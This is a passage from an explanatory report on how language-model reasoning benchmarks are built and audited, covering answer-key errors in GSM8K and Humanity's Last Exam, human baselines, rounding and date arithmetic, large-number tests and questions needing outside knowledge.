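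Testing questions on models first, and keeping only those the models fail, can raise the share of questions whose listed answer is wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly is counted as having failed, so the question passes. Suppose 3% of 1,000 attempted questions have a wrong listed answer and all 30 pass. About 19% of HLE attempts passed, which here would be 186 questions, so the faulty ones would make up 16% of those that passed. The 3% is invented, and some HLE attempts may have been retries of the same question, but neither changes the direction of the effect. The harder it is for a sound question to pass, the larger the share of faulty ones, and the more the benchmark relies on human reviewers to catch them.

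HLE's questions also test different abilities. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another describes a random process on a graph and asks for which classes of graph it settles into a uniform distribution. The first mostly requires knowing a fact, and the second mostly requires a proof or something close to one, but both count equally toward the score.

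### Auditing the answer key

To audit 15 older benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from each to several leading models and read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They expected the models to give the same alternative answer if the key was wrong, and different answers if the question was badly written. They corrected errors in the keys and removed bad questions.

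Of 300 randomly chosen GSM8K questions, 27 (9%) were faulty. Reviewers removed 26 and corrected the answer to the other. One of the removed questions has no right answer because the number of stalls changes halfway through. It starts with ten stalls that hold 20 cows each, but a farmer then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls".

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors. The audit found faults in 9% of its sample, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 13%, so sampling chance does not explain the gap. A stricter standard probably explains much of it, because the audit also counted ambiguous wording, and only one of the 27 faulty items was a sound question with a wrong answer. The audit's introduction gives the error rate as 5%, which does not match its own counts. The true rate could be higher than 9%, because nobody read the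 questions on which every model matched the answer key.

Models made an average of 10.1 errors on the GSM8K sample before the clean-up and 5.2 after it, so about half of their apparent failures were due to errors in the benchmark and the other half were real. The figures also imply that the average model gave the listed answer to about 22 of the 27 faulty questions. The models may have guessed what the question writers intended, but a model that matches the answer key on a question with no correct answer may also have seen the key. Auditors can look for such matches as a sign of contamination.

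The audit included three sets of program-generated logic questions. Only 9 of the 600 questions were faulty, all in one set. The generated questions did much better than GSM8K, at least on the accuracy of the answer key.

HLE is harder to audit because few people can judge the answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own agents to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

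One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, chemists predict it would be a solid, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse blamed this on the incentive to stump models, which rewards trick questions.

HLE's organisers replied with their own review. The revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts expert disagreement at about 18% on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. Even 18% is a large share for a benchmark on which developers compare models a few points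 apart.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which gave 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because the auditors lacked the expertise to check them.

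Neither of the last two figures is a count of wrong answers, since some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring. The scores shown here, as percentages on the text-only questions, can be used to estimate the share of questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
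|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If nothing else changed, the changed questions make up about 26% of the total, and the gains of the other three models in the table imply the same share. The share of faulty questions could be higher, since some of the uncertain questions may be faulty too.

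The corrected questions were also easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them after revision, but only about 24% on the unchanged ones. One possible explanation is that many of them passed the original filter because their answer keys were wrong. Another is that the auditors, who consulted models while making the repairs, moved some answers towards what models tend to say. Experts made the final decisions, but the published scores aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

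Some corrections are open to dispute. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the share of proposals that would be accepted if the same model played both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because the hardware runs slightly different calculations for the two roles, which produces slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. The original author seems to have had a real machine in mind, so the question was arguably ambiguous, and clarifying it would have been better than changing the answer.

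The faults affected the models' scores more than their ranking. The seven models for which Zhai and colleagues report results kept their order, except for two that had been tied. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.9. The models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between the two, fell from 63 to 28. Auditors with little time could start with the questions where strong models' confident answers are marked wrong.

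### A detective game with human players

Leelawat and Griffin took their questions from Watson & Holmes, a commercial board game in which players solve mysteries. The game comes without a digital version of its texts, and only a free tutorial case is distributed online, so the other cases are unlikely to be in models' training data.

A case opens with a story of about 600 words and two to five questions, such as how a victim died. The solver then visits about 15 locations in any order and reads roughly 160 words at each. Leelawat and Griffin removed the bidding between players and left out cases with visual clues or complicated special rules. That left 11 cases with 37 questions, plus one for practice. Solvers answered every question after the opening story and again after each location.

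Each answer earned between 0 points (nothing correct) and 3 (complete). The progressive score is the average over all stages of a case, the final score covers only the last stage, and the overall score is the average of the two. Nobody can get 3 overall, because the early stages lack essential clues. The best scores that any person or model achieved on each question average 2.45, a rough estimate of the highest achievable score.

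GPT-4.1 graded the answers using a detailed marking guide for each question. It agreed with a human marker 87.4% of the time, and human markers agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. However, the researchers wrote the answers used in this comparison, so it does not show whether GPT-4.1 grades answers written by models too generously. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that models used as graders favour systems built on their own family of models, and GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested.

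The human players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London. They worked through the cases one at a time over video calls and could take notes and reread everything. They earned an hourly wage, and the best scorer on each case received double pay.

| Solver | Progressive | Final | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
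| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |

GPT-5 finished only 0.11 points ahead of the best student, but its progressive score was 0.50 higher. Most of its lead came from getting answers right before all the evidence was in. Leelawat and Griffin describe some of its early answers as bold leaps from several slight clues that the students missed. The scoring favours such leaps, because a wrong guess scores no lower than a blank. Leelawat and Griffin suggest that more discussion after the practice case might have helped the students understand how much the early answers counted.

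Students who spent longer on the cases also did better. On that trend, someone taking 75 minutes per case would score 0.60 higher than someone taking 50, a difference nearly as large as GPT-5's lead of 0.67 over the average student. Slower students may have been better at the task anyway, but a human baseline can clearly change a lot depending on who takes part and how hard they try.

With so few students and questions, the comparison is imprecise. The best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of people like these students, with a 95% interval from 86 to 100. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is the 53rd percentile, with an interval from 0 to 91, which is too wide to be informative. Scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the standard error of an average over 37 questions is 0.89 / √37, or about 0.15. Halving the standard error would take 148 questions. The calculation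 treats the questions as independent, but a solver who misreads one clue can miss several answers in the same case, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The questions also mix several kinds of reasoning. In the tutorial case, a man is found dead with foam around his mouth and a puncture wound in his chest. Somebody has recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. To conclude that he died from an injection, the solver has to rule out swallowed poison (deduction), apply general knowledge about strychnine (induction) and find the story that best explains all the clues (abduction).

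Leelawat and Griffin had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rate how much each question depended on each type of reasoning. None of the ratings predicted whether models would do better or worse than students on a case as a whole. Models and people may find the same kinds of reasoning hard, or the ratings may be too rough to show a difference. The researchers admit that questions mixing several types of reasoning are very difficult to rate. Models did worse relative to the students on longer cases, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words, so the overall score partly reflects how well a model handles long texts.

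### Are real questions valid because they are real?

One argument for authentic questions, made by Leelawat and Griffin, is that success on narrow, artificial tasks may not carry over to ordinary life. They propose more natural tasks as a remedy. The argument has some force because a 300-word forum post, unlike a question such as the one about Maria's pencils, requires the reader to work out which details matter.

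Realistic questions alone don't make a benchmark valid, because validity depends on what can be inferred from a score about the test-taker. Across the models that had taken all the tests, scores on the detective game correlated between 0.64 and 0.73 with scores on four other benchmarks, including HLE, so the game measures something partly different from the others. The difference could be skill at everyday reasoning, but the correlations can't rule out that it comes from the game's long texts or its reward for early guesses.

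A medical licensing exam covers a small sample of what a doctor needs. It works reasonably well for people because those who pass have usually also spent years in training, learning much that the exam leaves out. A model can pass without any of that training, after reading textbooks and thousands of past questions. The same question can therefore measure medical competence in a student and familiarity with exam questions in a model. To address this, MedQA-CS, a later benchmark, has models play the student in a simulated clinical examination and give open-ended answers.

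A model may also remember the culprits in more detective novels than a person would, since few people have read them all. The WHODUNIT benchmark asks models to name the culprit in published mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie. GPT-4o succeeded in 84% of the stories, and changing the characters' names or the theme lowered its accuracy by only 1–3%. Leelawat and Griffin interpret the drop as a sign that the model had seen the originals, and doubt that new names fully remove that advantage. A small drop could also mean that the model mostly reasoned its way to the answer. Although the stories are authentic, the score doesn't show which explanation is right. New questions in the same style, such as those in GSM1k for grade-school mathematics, give better evidence.

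Examiners also assume that people who can solve hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones of the same kind. Vendrow and colleagues found that this did not hold for the models of early 2025. In one of their problems, a school has 67 classrooms of 66 students and needs buses with 6 seats each. The answer is exactly 737. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 but then rounded up to 738, with the explanation that the number of buses must be whole. It made this mistake on 20% of its attempts at similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

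## Choosing the numbers: sampled values and authentic arithmetic

The model that answered 738 buses when 737 were enough had divided correctly but made the wrong decision about what to do with the result. Whether a benchmark tests such decisions depends largely on how its builder chooses the numbers.

Authentic arithmetic uses quantities, units and rounding rules from a real situation. A bus has a certain number of seats and February has 28 or 29 days, even if other numbers would make the calculation neater. Sampled values are numbers that a program draws from a range set by the builder, as in the template about Maria's pencils. A program can also produce authentic arithmetic, but only if the builder gives it realistic ranges and the right rounding rule.

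In *Impact of authenticity on sense making in word problem solving*, Palm (2007) describes how a school problem should match a real situation. The event should be one that could happen, the question should be one that somebody involved might ask, and the numbers should be close to the real ones. The solver should also know what the answer is for, because the purpose can determine the rounding. An answer of 7.5 buses may be good enough for discussing costs, but an order for buses needs a whole number.

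### Buses and dates

Suppose 1,128 soldiers travel in buses that hold 36 each. Dividing 1,128 by 36 gives 31 full buses with 12 soldiers left over, so the army needs 32 buses. Other questions need the same division but have different answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many buses does the army need? | 32 |
| How many buses can it fill completely? | 31 |
| If it fills those first, how many soldiers ride in the last bus? | 12 |
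| If 36 kitchens share 1,128 kg of rice equally, how much does each get? | 31⅓ kg |

A template that accepts only exact division never tests the choice between rounding up and rounding down. It would reject 1,128 soldiers and accept 1,116 or 1,152, which need no rounding.

The builder could keep the remainders and have the answer program round up, but this creates a shortcut. If the program draws the number of soldiers at random, about 35 in 36 questions have a remainder. A model that always drops the remainder and adds one would score about 97%, failing only when the division is exact. Vendrow and colleagues found that the model in the school-bus example made this mistake more often when the correct answer had few divisors, although the number of divisors should not affect the rounding. The builder therefore needs to deliberately include exact divisions and situations that require rounding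 down.

Arithmetic with dates depends on the calendar. From 28 January to 3 March is 34 days in an ordinary year (3 to the end of January, 28 in February and 3 in March) and 35 in a leap year. The solver has to know the lengths of the months, and the question must give the year to have a single answer. The situation determines whether to count both end dates. In an ordinary year, a hotel guest who arrives on 28 January and leaves on 3 March stays 34 nights, but a patient who takes one pill a day from the first date through the last takes 35 pills.

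A solver who wrongly treats every month as 30 days long gets 35. That is correct in a leap year, because January's extra day makes up for February's missing one, so the question reveals the mistake only if it is set in an ordinary year.

Random sampling rarely produces such cases. If a program picks a random date in an ordinary year and asks what the date will be 34 days later, the period crosses the end of February for only 34 of the 365 starting dates, so more than 90% of the questions would not test whether the solver knows how long February is.

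### How many word problems need judgement

Researchers in mathematics education have studied this kind of judgement for decades. They distinguish standard problems, which a solver can answer by applying the obvious operations to the given numbers, from problematic ones, where doing so gives an unrealistic answer. In a classic problematic question, the solver must work out how many 1-metre planks Steve can saw from four 2.5-metre planks. The answer is 8, because he cannot join the leftover half-metre pieces. If he had four 2.5-litre containers of water instead, he could fill ten 1-litre bottles.

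*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 213 studies, published up to the end of 2024, that tested language models on word problems. Together, the studies used 84 collections of problems. GSM8K appeared in 146 studies and SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, in 64. Only three studies used problems that education researchers had designed to find out how people solve them.

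For their own tests, Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from each of GSM8K and SVAMP. They added 39 problems from classic studies of problematic questions and 48 typical of mathematics education, many of them based on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They sorted all 287 problems into four types.

| Source | Standard | Needs real-world judgement | Unrealistic but solvable | No sensible answer |
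|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 74 | 0 | 17 | 9 |
| GSM8K | 95 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Mathematics education | 43 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Classic studies | 1 | 20 | 0 | 18 |

Only 2 of the 200 problems sampled from the two most popular collections needed real-world judgement. The samples are small, but such problems are still unlikely to make up more than about 7% of GSM8K.

Such problems do exist in older collections. *EDUMATH* (2025) reproduces one from ASDiv, the collection on which SVAMP is based. Jawbreakers come in packages of 8, Sarah ate 20, and the solver must work out how many she has left. This requires realising that she bought whole packages and needed at least three, which would leave 4 sweets. But she could also have bought four packages, which would leave 12. When real-world judgement narrows the possible answers but leaves more than one, an answer key with a single number marks some reasonable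 answers wrong.

Strohmaier and colleagues gave each problem five times to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and a researcher classified the answers by hand. The models scored between 86% and 100% on standard problems. On problems that needed real-world judgement, GPT-3.5 Turbo took the situation into account in 47% of its answers and the reasoning model o3 in 85%. GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to 80% of the problems from the classic studies. Nearly half of those problems have no sensible answer, such as working out a captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on the ship, so the 80% also measures whether the model rejects questions that can't be answered.

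One problem asks how many 1.5-metre pieces of rope a man must tie together to stretch between two poles 12 metres apart. Dividing gives 8, but the knots use up some rope. Only one of the five models' 25 attempts, by GPT-5, was correct. If each knot uses 10 cm of rope, 9 pieces are enough, but if each uses 20 cm, 9 pieces reach only 11.9 metres and the man needs 10. A benchmark builder who wants a single number in the answer key has to state how much rope a knot takes, and the solver will then know to account for the knots.

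Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models do not make sense of word problems. They argue that models predict text from learned probabilities and never form a picture of the situation. o3's 85% is hard to reconcile with such a general conclusion, and children do much worse on problems of this kind. In *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer describe a test of Flemish 10- and 11-year-olds in which only 17% of reactions to problematic questions were realistic.

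Children often fail to use knowledge they have. Schoenfeld (2013), in *Mathematical Modeling, Sense Making, and the Common Core State Standards*, calls classroom word problems "cover stories for arithmetic", and pupils learn to treat them that way. De Corte and colleagues describe an experiment in which only 2 of 20 children gave a realistic answer to a bus question in a written test. When children had to order minivans by telephone for a class party, 16 of 20 gave an appropriate answer.

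Palm found a smaller effect from changing only the text. In a study of 161 Swedish fifth-graders, some read a bare question about 360 students and buses with 48 seats, while others had to fill in an order form for the buses. The share of realistic solutions was 75% for the bare question and 95% for the form. For a plank question, a fuller description of the situation raised the share from 30% to 58%.

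Models may respond to such cues too. Strohmaier and colleagues told the models that they were solving a mathematical word problem, which may have encouraged them to follow school conventions. But the classic problems have been in print for decades, so the models may have seen them with a discussion of the trap. The researchers wrote new versions of the PISA problems to guard against contamination, but took the classic ones from published studies. A builder could test the effect of school conventions by writing questions with new numbers and settings, then asking each one both as a bare exercise and as part of a practical task.

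Random changes to the numbers can also make a problem absurd. In one tested problem, Lewis saves $275 a week during a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, or nearly 23 years. o3's answer was $324,775, with no comment on the length of the harvest. The multiplication is correct, so the answer would be marked correct on a benchmark that checks only the final number.

### What larger numbers measure

Most benchmark problems use small numbers. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that about 95% of the numbers in GSM8K's questions and answers are below 1,000. The share is 98% for both SVAMP and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. To test models outside this range, Shrestha and colleagues built GSM-Ranges, which puts much larger numbers into GSM8K questions than the variants by Mirzadeh and colleagues do.

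They excluded questions whose solutions involve division or fractions, because new numbers could produce situations such as five people split evenly between two rooms. This avoids impossible questions but also removes every problem like the one about the soldiers. They turned 100 of the remaining questions into templates with six levels. At level 1, each number is replaced by another with the same number of digits. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each level after that multiplies the range by ten, reaching 1 million to 10 million at level 6. Where the answer is a product, only one factor grows. Each level has 50 variants of every template, or 5,000 questions.

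In one original question, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students who pay $15 each, so she makes $7,425 a week. In a level 6 version, she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday, each with 25 students who pay $35 each, and makes about $20.5 billion a week. Both versions take the same steps to solve, but no dance teacher could teach that many classes.

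Shrestha and colleagues separated calculation mistakes from reasoning mistakes by having GPT-4o rewrite each wrong solution as a short program that follows the same steps. If the program gives the right answer, the reasoning was sound and the tested model had miscalculated or miscopied a number; if not, they count a reasoning error. They gave GPT-4o the numbers from the question but not its text, because with the full text it tended to repair faulty reasoning. In a manual check of 200 cases, the method classified 197 correctly.

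The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the lowest and highest levels, before and after correcting calculation and copying errors. These percentages are calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | Level 1, as given | Level 1, corrected | Level 6, as given | Level 6, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.1 | 75.7 | 24.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.6 | 85.5 | 11.8 | 80.6 |
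| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.0 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 94.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| o3-mini | 95 | 95 | 96 | 96 |

Llama 3.2 3B loses 72 points between the two levels but only about 5 after correction, so nearly all of its drop is due to arithmetic. The size of the numbers can also change which model scores higher. With large numbers, Gemma 2 2B gets twice as many answers right as Llama, even though Llama reasons correctly far more often, so comparing their reasoning by uncorrected scores would favor the wrong model.

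Some models also made more reasoning errors as the numbers grew, with an increase of 14 points for Gemma, although the steps needed were the same. The grading method's small error rate cannot explain an increase that large. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that models are less familiar with large numbers from training. They also let four of the smaller models attempt each of 100 questions per level up to 48 times. The models reasoned correctly at least once on nearly as many questions at level 6 as at level 1, so they could still find the right method with large numbers, but did so less reliably.

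Their claim that models calculate worse inside a word problem than in isolation has weaker support. They took calculations that models had got wrong in word problems and gave them to the models again on their own. The models got many of them right the second time, but this would happen even if the setting made no difference, because results on a set made up only of failures are almost certain to improve on a second try. A fair comparison would also include calculations that the models had got right.

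### Numbers chosen for hand calculation

Bean and colleagues warn that scores on a calculator-free exam, such as the American mathematics exam AIME, predict little about how models handle larger numbers.

An invented question in the same style asks for the remainder when 7²⁰²⁶ is divided by 1,000. 7²⁰²⁶ has 1,713 digits, but the last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps. Since 2,026 is 6 more than a multiple of 20, 7²⁰²⁶ ends in the same three digits as 7⁶, which is 117,649, so the remainder is 649. The question tests whether the solver can find the pattern and requires almost no difficult arithmetic.

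Neat numbers also help solvers check their work. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a candidate who gets 31⅓ as a final answer knows it is wrong. In the bus problem, 31⅓ is a correct intermediate result that the solver has to interpret.

The warning about larger numbers matters more for some models than for others. It clearly applies to Llama 3.2 3B, whose arithmetic breaks down in GSM-Ranges. The reasoning model o3-mini, released in early 2025, handled numbers in the millions with almost no calculation errors, although GSM-Ranges covers only simple school arithmetic. For a model like o3-mini, AIME's lack of questions that require rounding or a calendar is probably a more serious gap than the size of its numbers.

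### What a calculator or code tool changes

The corrected scores in the GSM-Ranges table roughly estimate how each model would score with a calculator. They are slightly too high, because the method also corrects numbers that the model copied wrongly, which a calculator would not do. Such copying errors appeared in 4 of 100 answers sampled from Qwen 2.5 7B at level 6.

A solver with a calculator still has to choose the operation and interpret the result. In the soldiers problem, the calculator gives 31.33, and the solver has to conclude that the army needs 32 buses. Palm's pupils all had calculators on their desks, though most had little experience with them, and a quarter of those who got the bare bus question still failed to give a realistic solution. A date program will correctly count the days from 28 January to 3 March, but the model has to supply the year and determine whether to include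 both end dates.

Bean and colleagues suggest that models answer with an expression, which the scoring program evaluates. With this format, the test still requires this judgement. For the bus problem, 1128 / 36 evaluates to 31.33 and earns no points, so the model has to include an instruction to round up.

A code tool can remove some of the reasoning from a question as well as the arithmetic. One line of code finds the remainder when 7²⁰²⁶ is divided by a given number, so the model doesn't need to find the repeating pattern in the remainders. Code can also solve some counting problems by listing every possibility. On questions like these, a score with code measures whether the model can turn a problem into a program, while a score without it measures whether the model can find a method that works by hand, so builders who allow tools should report the two separately.

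A calculator makes little difference to stronger models on school problems. Across 600 GSM-Ranges questions, o3-mini made 3 calculation or copying errors and 30 reasoning errors. Some of those 30 may be due to the questions rather than the model, because the templates may have carried over faulty questions from GSM8K. Giving the model a tool would not correct those questions.

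## Deciding whether a question needs outside knowledge

Someone who doesn't know that a dozen is twelve can't solve the problem about Beth's cookies, however good they are at arithmetic. Benchmark builders therefore have to decide how much outside knowledge their questions should require.

A question is self-contained if it states every fact needed to answer it, and knowledge-dependent if it leaves out at least one. The question about Maria's pencils is self-contained. "How old was Louis XIV when his father died?" is knowledge-dependent. To work out that he was four, the solver has to know that his father was Louis XIII, who died in May 1643, and that Louis XIV was born in September 1638.

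Every question relies on some knowledge it doesn't state. Even Maria's assumes that the reader knows what giving something away means. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) count facts about named entities, such as a particular person or place, as factual knowledge. They treat arithmetic or the idea of a university as general knowledge that any reasoning test may assume. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place tasks on a continuum from recalling a fact and using it almost unchanged to deriving the answer by calculating, comparing or combining information. Most tasks need both recall and derivation, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one a model relied on.

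### Why templates usually state their facts

A template's answer program can only compute with values it has been given. If those values are invented numbers, they are easy to print in the question. A template that relies on real facts needs a reliable table of them, which takes more work. TempReason took its table from Wikidata.

For *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) built a smaller table by hand. They sampled 400 questions from TempReason and rewrote usable ones as undated statements about events. Then they looked up each date on the web, stopping when they had 50 valid events. They checked the list using two chatbots with web search, then made minor corrections and replaced one event. They also added 20 well-known facts, such as the terms of recent American presidents. A program can generate any number of puzzles from this table, but they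 all draw on the same few dozen facts, so a model that has learned those facts no longer needs to look anything up.

Real questions tend to leave facts out because people don't say what they expect the listener to know, and often don't know which facts matter. Someone who asks whether they can take a medicine with grapefruit juice doesn't explain how the two interact, because that is what they want to find out.

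### What missing facts do to a score

A simple model shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose an item requires k facts, the solver knows each with probability p, and the reasoning succeeds with probability r once all the facts are available. Then

accuracy ≈ r × p^k

The question about Louis XIV needs three facts. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.95, accuracy on questions like it is 0.95 × 0.9³, or about 0.69. If the question states the facts, accuracy is 0.95. The reasoning is equally good in both cases, but accuracy differs by 26 points. With five missing facts, accuracy would fall to 0.56.

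Missing facts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model knows every fact but reasons correctly only 75% of the time. It outscores the first model on the knowledge-dependent items, 75% to 69%, but scores lower when the facts are supplied, 75% to 95%.

The formula assumes that the solver knows or doesn't know each fact independently of the others. But a model that has read little about an obscure king will probably lack several facts about him at once. In the extreme case, it knows all three facts for 90% of the items and none for the rest. Accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, although the model still knows 90% of the facts.

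It also assumes that nobody gets the right answer by guessing. If the questions are yes/no and solvers who can't work out the answer guess correctly half the time, the two scores become about 85% and 98%. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 13, so scores on yes/no questions show only half the effect of the missing facts.

Even a single value of p for each fact is a simplification. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a fact a model learns on one task during training often does not appear on others. A model may therefore give the year of Louis XIII's death when asked directly but fail to use it in a question about his son's age.

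Recall is not fully independent of reasoning either. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of factual knowledge about Korea, reports that most model families became more accurate when they reasoned before answering. One model's F-score rose only from 32.6 to 34.3, and the gains were larger when the question was in the model's weaker language. Reasoning seems to help models recall facts they already have, so a model that reasons better may also have a somewhat higher p.

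### Inventing the rules

A test can exclude outside knowledge by asking about something that didn't exist before. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) has 125 rules, 25 in each of five categories, and ten questions for each rule. The rules define new mathematical symbols, logical terms, ciphers, puzzles and fictional worlds. Most are altered versions of existing material, and the model receives the full rule with each question. One cipher replaces F with "3^3" and G with "4^1", so "3^34^1" decodes to FG, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered FO.

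Ma and colleagues call such tasks "knowledge-orthogonal". In their definition, R is the rule, K is background knowledge, and P is how strongly each supports the correct answer. The influence of background knowledge is

β = [P(R, K) − P(R)] / P(R)

A task qualifies if β is close to zero or negative, meaning that knowledge adds almost nothing or gets in the way, and if the rule is far more useful than knowledge alone. β is hard to measure directly because nobody can remove the background knowledge from a trained model, but a researcher can remove the rule and see how well the model does without it.

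Of the models Ma and colleagues tested in 2024, o1-preview scored highest, at 72.9%, and GPT-4o scored 58.0%. Without the rules, GPT-4o's score fell to 12.6%. The table shows GPT-4o's scores by category, each as a percentage of 250 questions.

| Category | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Operation (new symbols) | 86.0 | 12.8 |
| Logic | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Cipher | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| Puzzle | 16.8 | 12.8 |
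| Counterfactual (fictional worlds) | 92.0 | 9.2 |

In four categories, the rules clearly matter. In the puzzle category, the difference of four points could be due to chance. Many of these puzzles resemble well-known games such as sudoku, so GPT-4o may have recognised them without the rules. It also solved so few with the rules that its score could hardly fall without them. The overall drop to 12.6% therefore doesn't show that the puzzles are independent of prior knowledge.

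One puzzle asks for the fewest steps from HEAD to TALE, changing one letter at a time and using only valid words. The answer key gives five steps, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL and TALE. But "hele" is a rare English verb meaning to hide or cover, and if it counts, four steps are enough, through HELD, HELE, HALE and TALE. The puzzle specifies everything except which words are valid, and the correct answer depends on that.

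### Leaving the steps unstated

In 2021, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* with StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that state neither the facts nor the steps needed to answer them. To answer the question in the title, a solver has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date the laptop was invented. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" requires the same facts but states the comparison.

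Paid writers received a Wikipedia term and a yes-or-no answer, and wrote a question to fit both. They saw only a short description of the term, because writers who see a whole passage tend to reuse its wording. The system rejected a question if at least four of five fixed models answered it correctly, or if all three models in a second group did. Geva and colleagues kept retraining the second group on the accepted questions, so writers couldn't keep reusing a pattern that had worked. More than half of the questions failed these checks. Other workers then broke each accepted question into steps and found Wikipedia paragraphs for the steps that needed facts.

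Geva and colleagues answered 100 of the questions with access to Wikipedia and got 87% right. Most of their errors came from not finding the evidence. The models' scores, from 2021, are mainly of historical interest, but comparing the conditions is still useful. All four rows in the table come from versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Always giving the more common answer scored 53.9%.

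| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 63.6 |
| Paragraphs found by a search program | 63.6 |
| The correct paragraphs | 70.7 |
| The correct paragraphs and the steps | 72.0 |

Giving the model the correct paragraphs raised its score by seven points. Search added nothing because it found fewer than a fifth of those paragraphs. Adding the steps raised the score by another 1.3 points, little more than the variation between training runs. With both the paragraphs and the steps, the model still scored 15 points below humans, so missing knowledge explained only part of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from incomplete paragraphs. Experts checked the paragraphs that one worker had chosen for each of 100 questions and found them sufficient for only 79.

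### Adding a templated step to a factual question

*MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) combines existing factual questions with templates. It starts with 462 questions that require two facts, such as when Louis XIV's father was born (27 September 1601). One of its 97 templates asks for the date a given number of weeks later, so the new question might ask for the date three weeks after the father's birth. The answer, 18 October 1601, appears in neither of the two paragraphs the model receives, so the model cannot copy it from the text.

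The program produced 4,487 questions. Annotators checked 1,408 of them, corrected the wording of 408 and marked 81 as having serious problems. Further removals left 1,118 questions in the verified set. Nearly a third of the checked questions needed repair, which is high for templates, probably because the program had to fit phrases from existing questions into new sentences.

Some questions need outside knowledge even when the paragraphs are supplied. One asks for the binary code of the first letter of an author's first name in lowercase. The paragraphs contain the facts about the author, William Shakespeare, but not the character code, so the solver has to know that computers store "w" as 1110111.

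GPT-4 Turbo scored highest in 2024, with 73.3% on a sample of 150 questions, compared with an average of 84.3% for people. Llama 3 70B's best score was 59.2%. To find where the models failed, Schnitzler and colleagues also asked them the original two-fact question and each smaller question within it. GPT-4 Turbo answered every version correctly for only 38.7% of the items.

For 28.7% of the items, the model answered the two-fact question correctly but got at least one of its component questions wrong. This should not happen under the formula, where one missing fact makes the answer wrong. Schnitzler and colleagues interpret it as shortcut reasoning, in which the model picks a plausible answer out of the paragraphs without following the chain. If a paragraph contains only one date, for example, the model can guess that date. Exact-match scoring may have rejected some correct answers to component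 questions because of their form, so 28.7% is probably an upper estimate of how often shortcuts occurred.

### The same puzzles with and without dates

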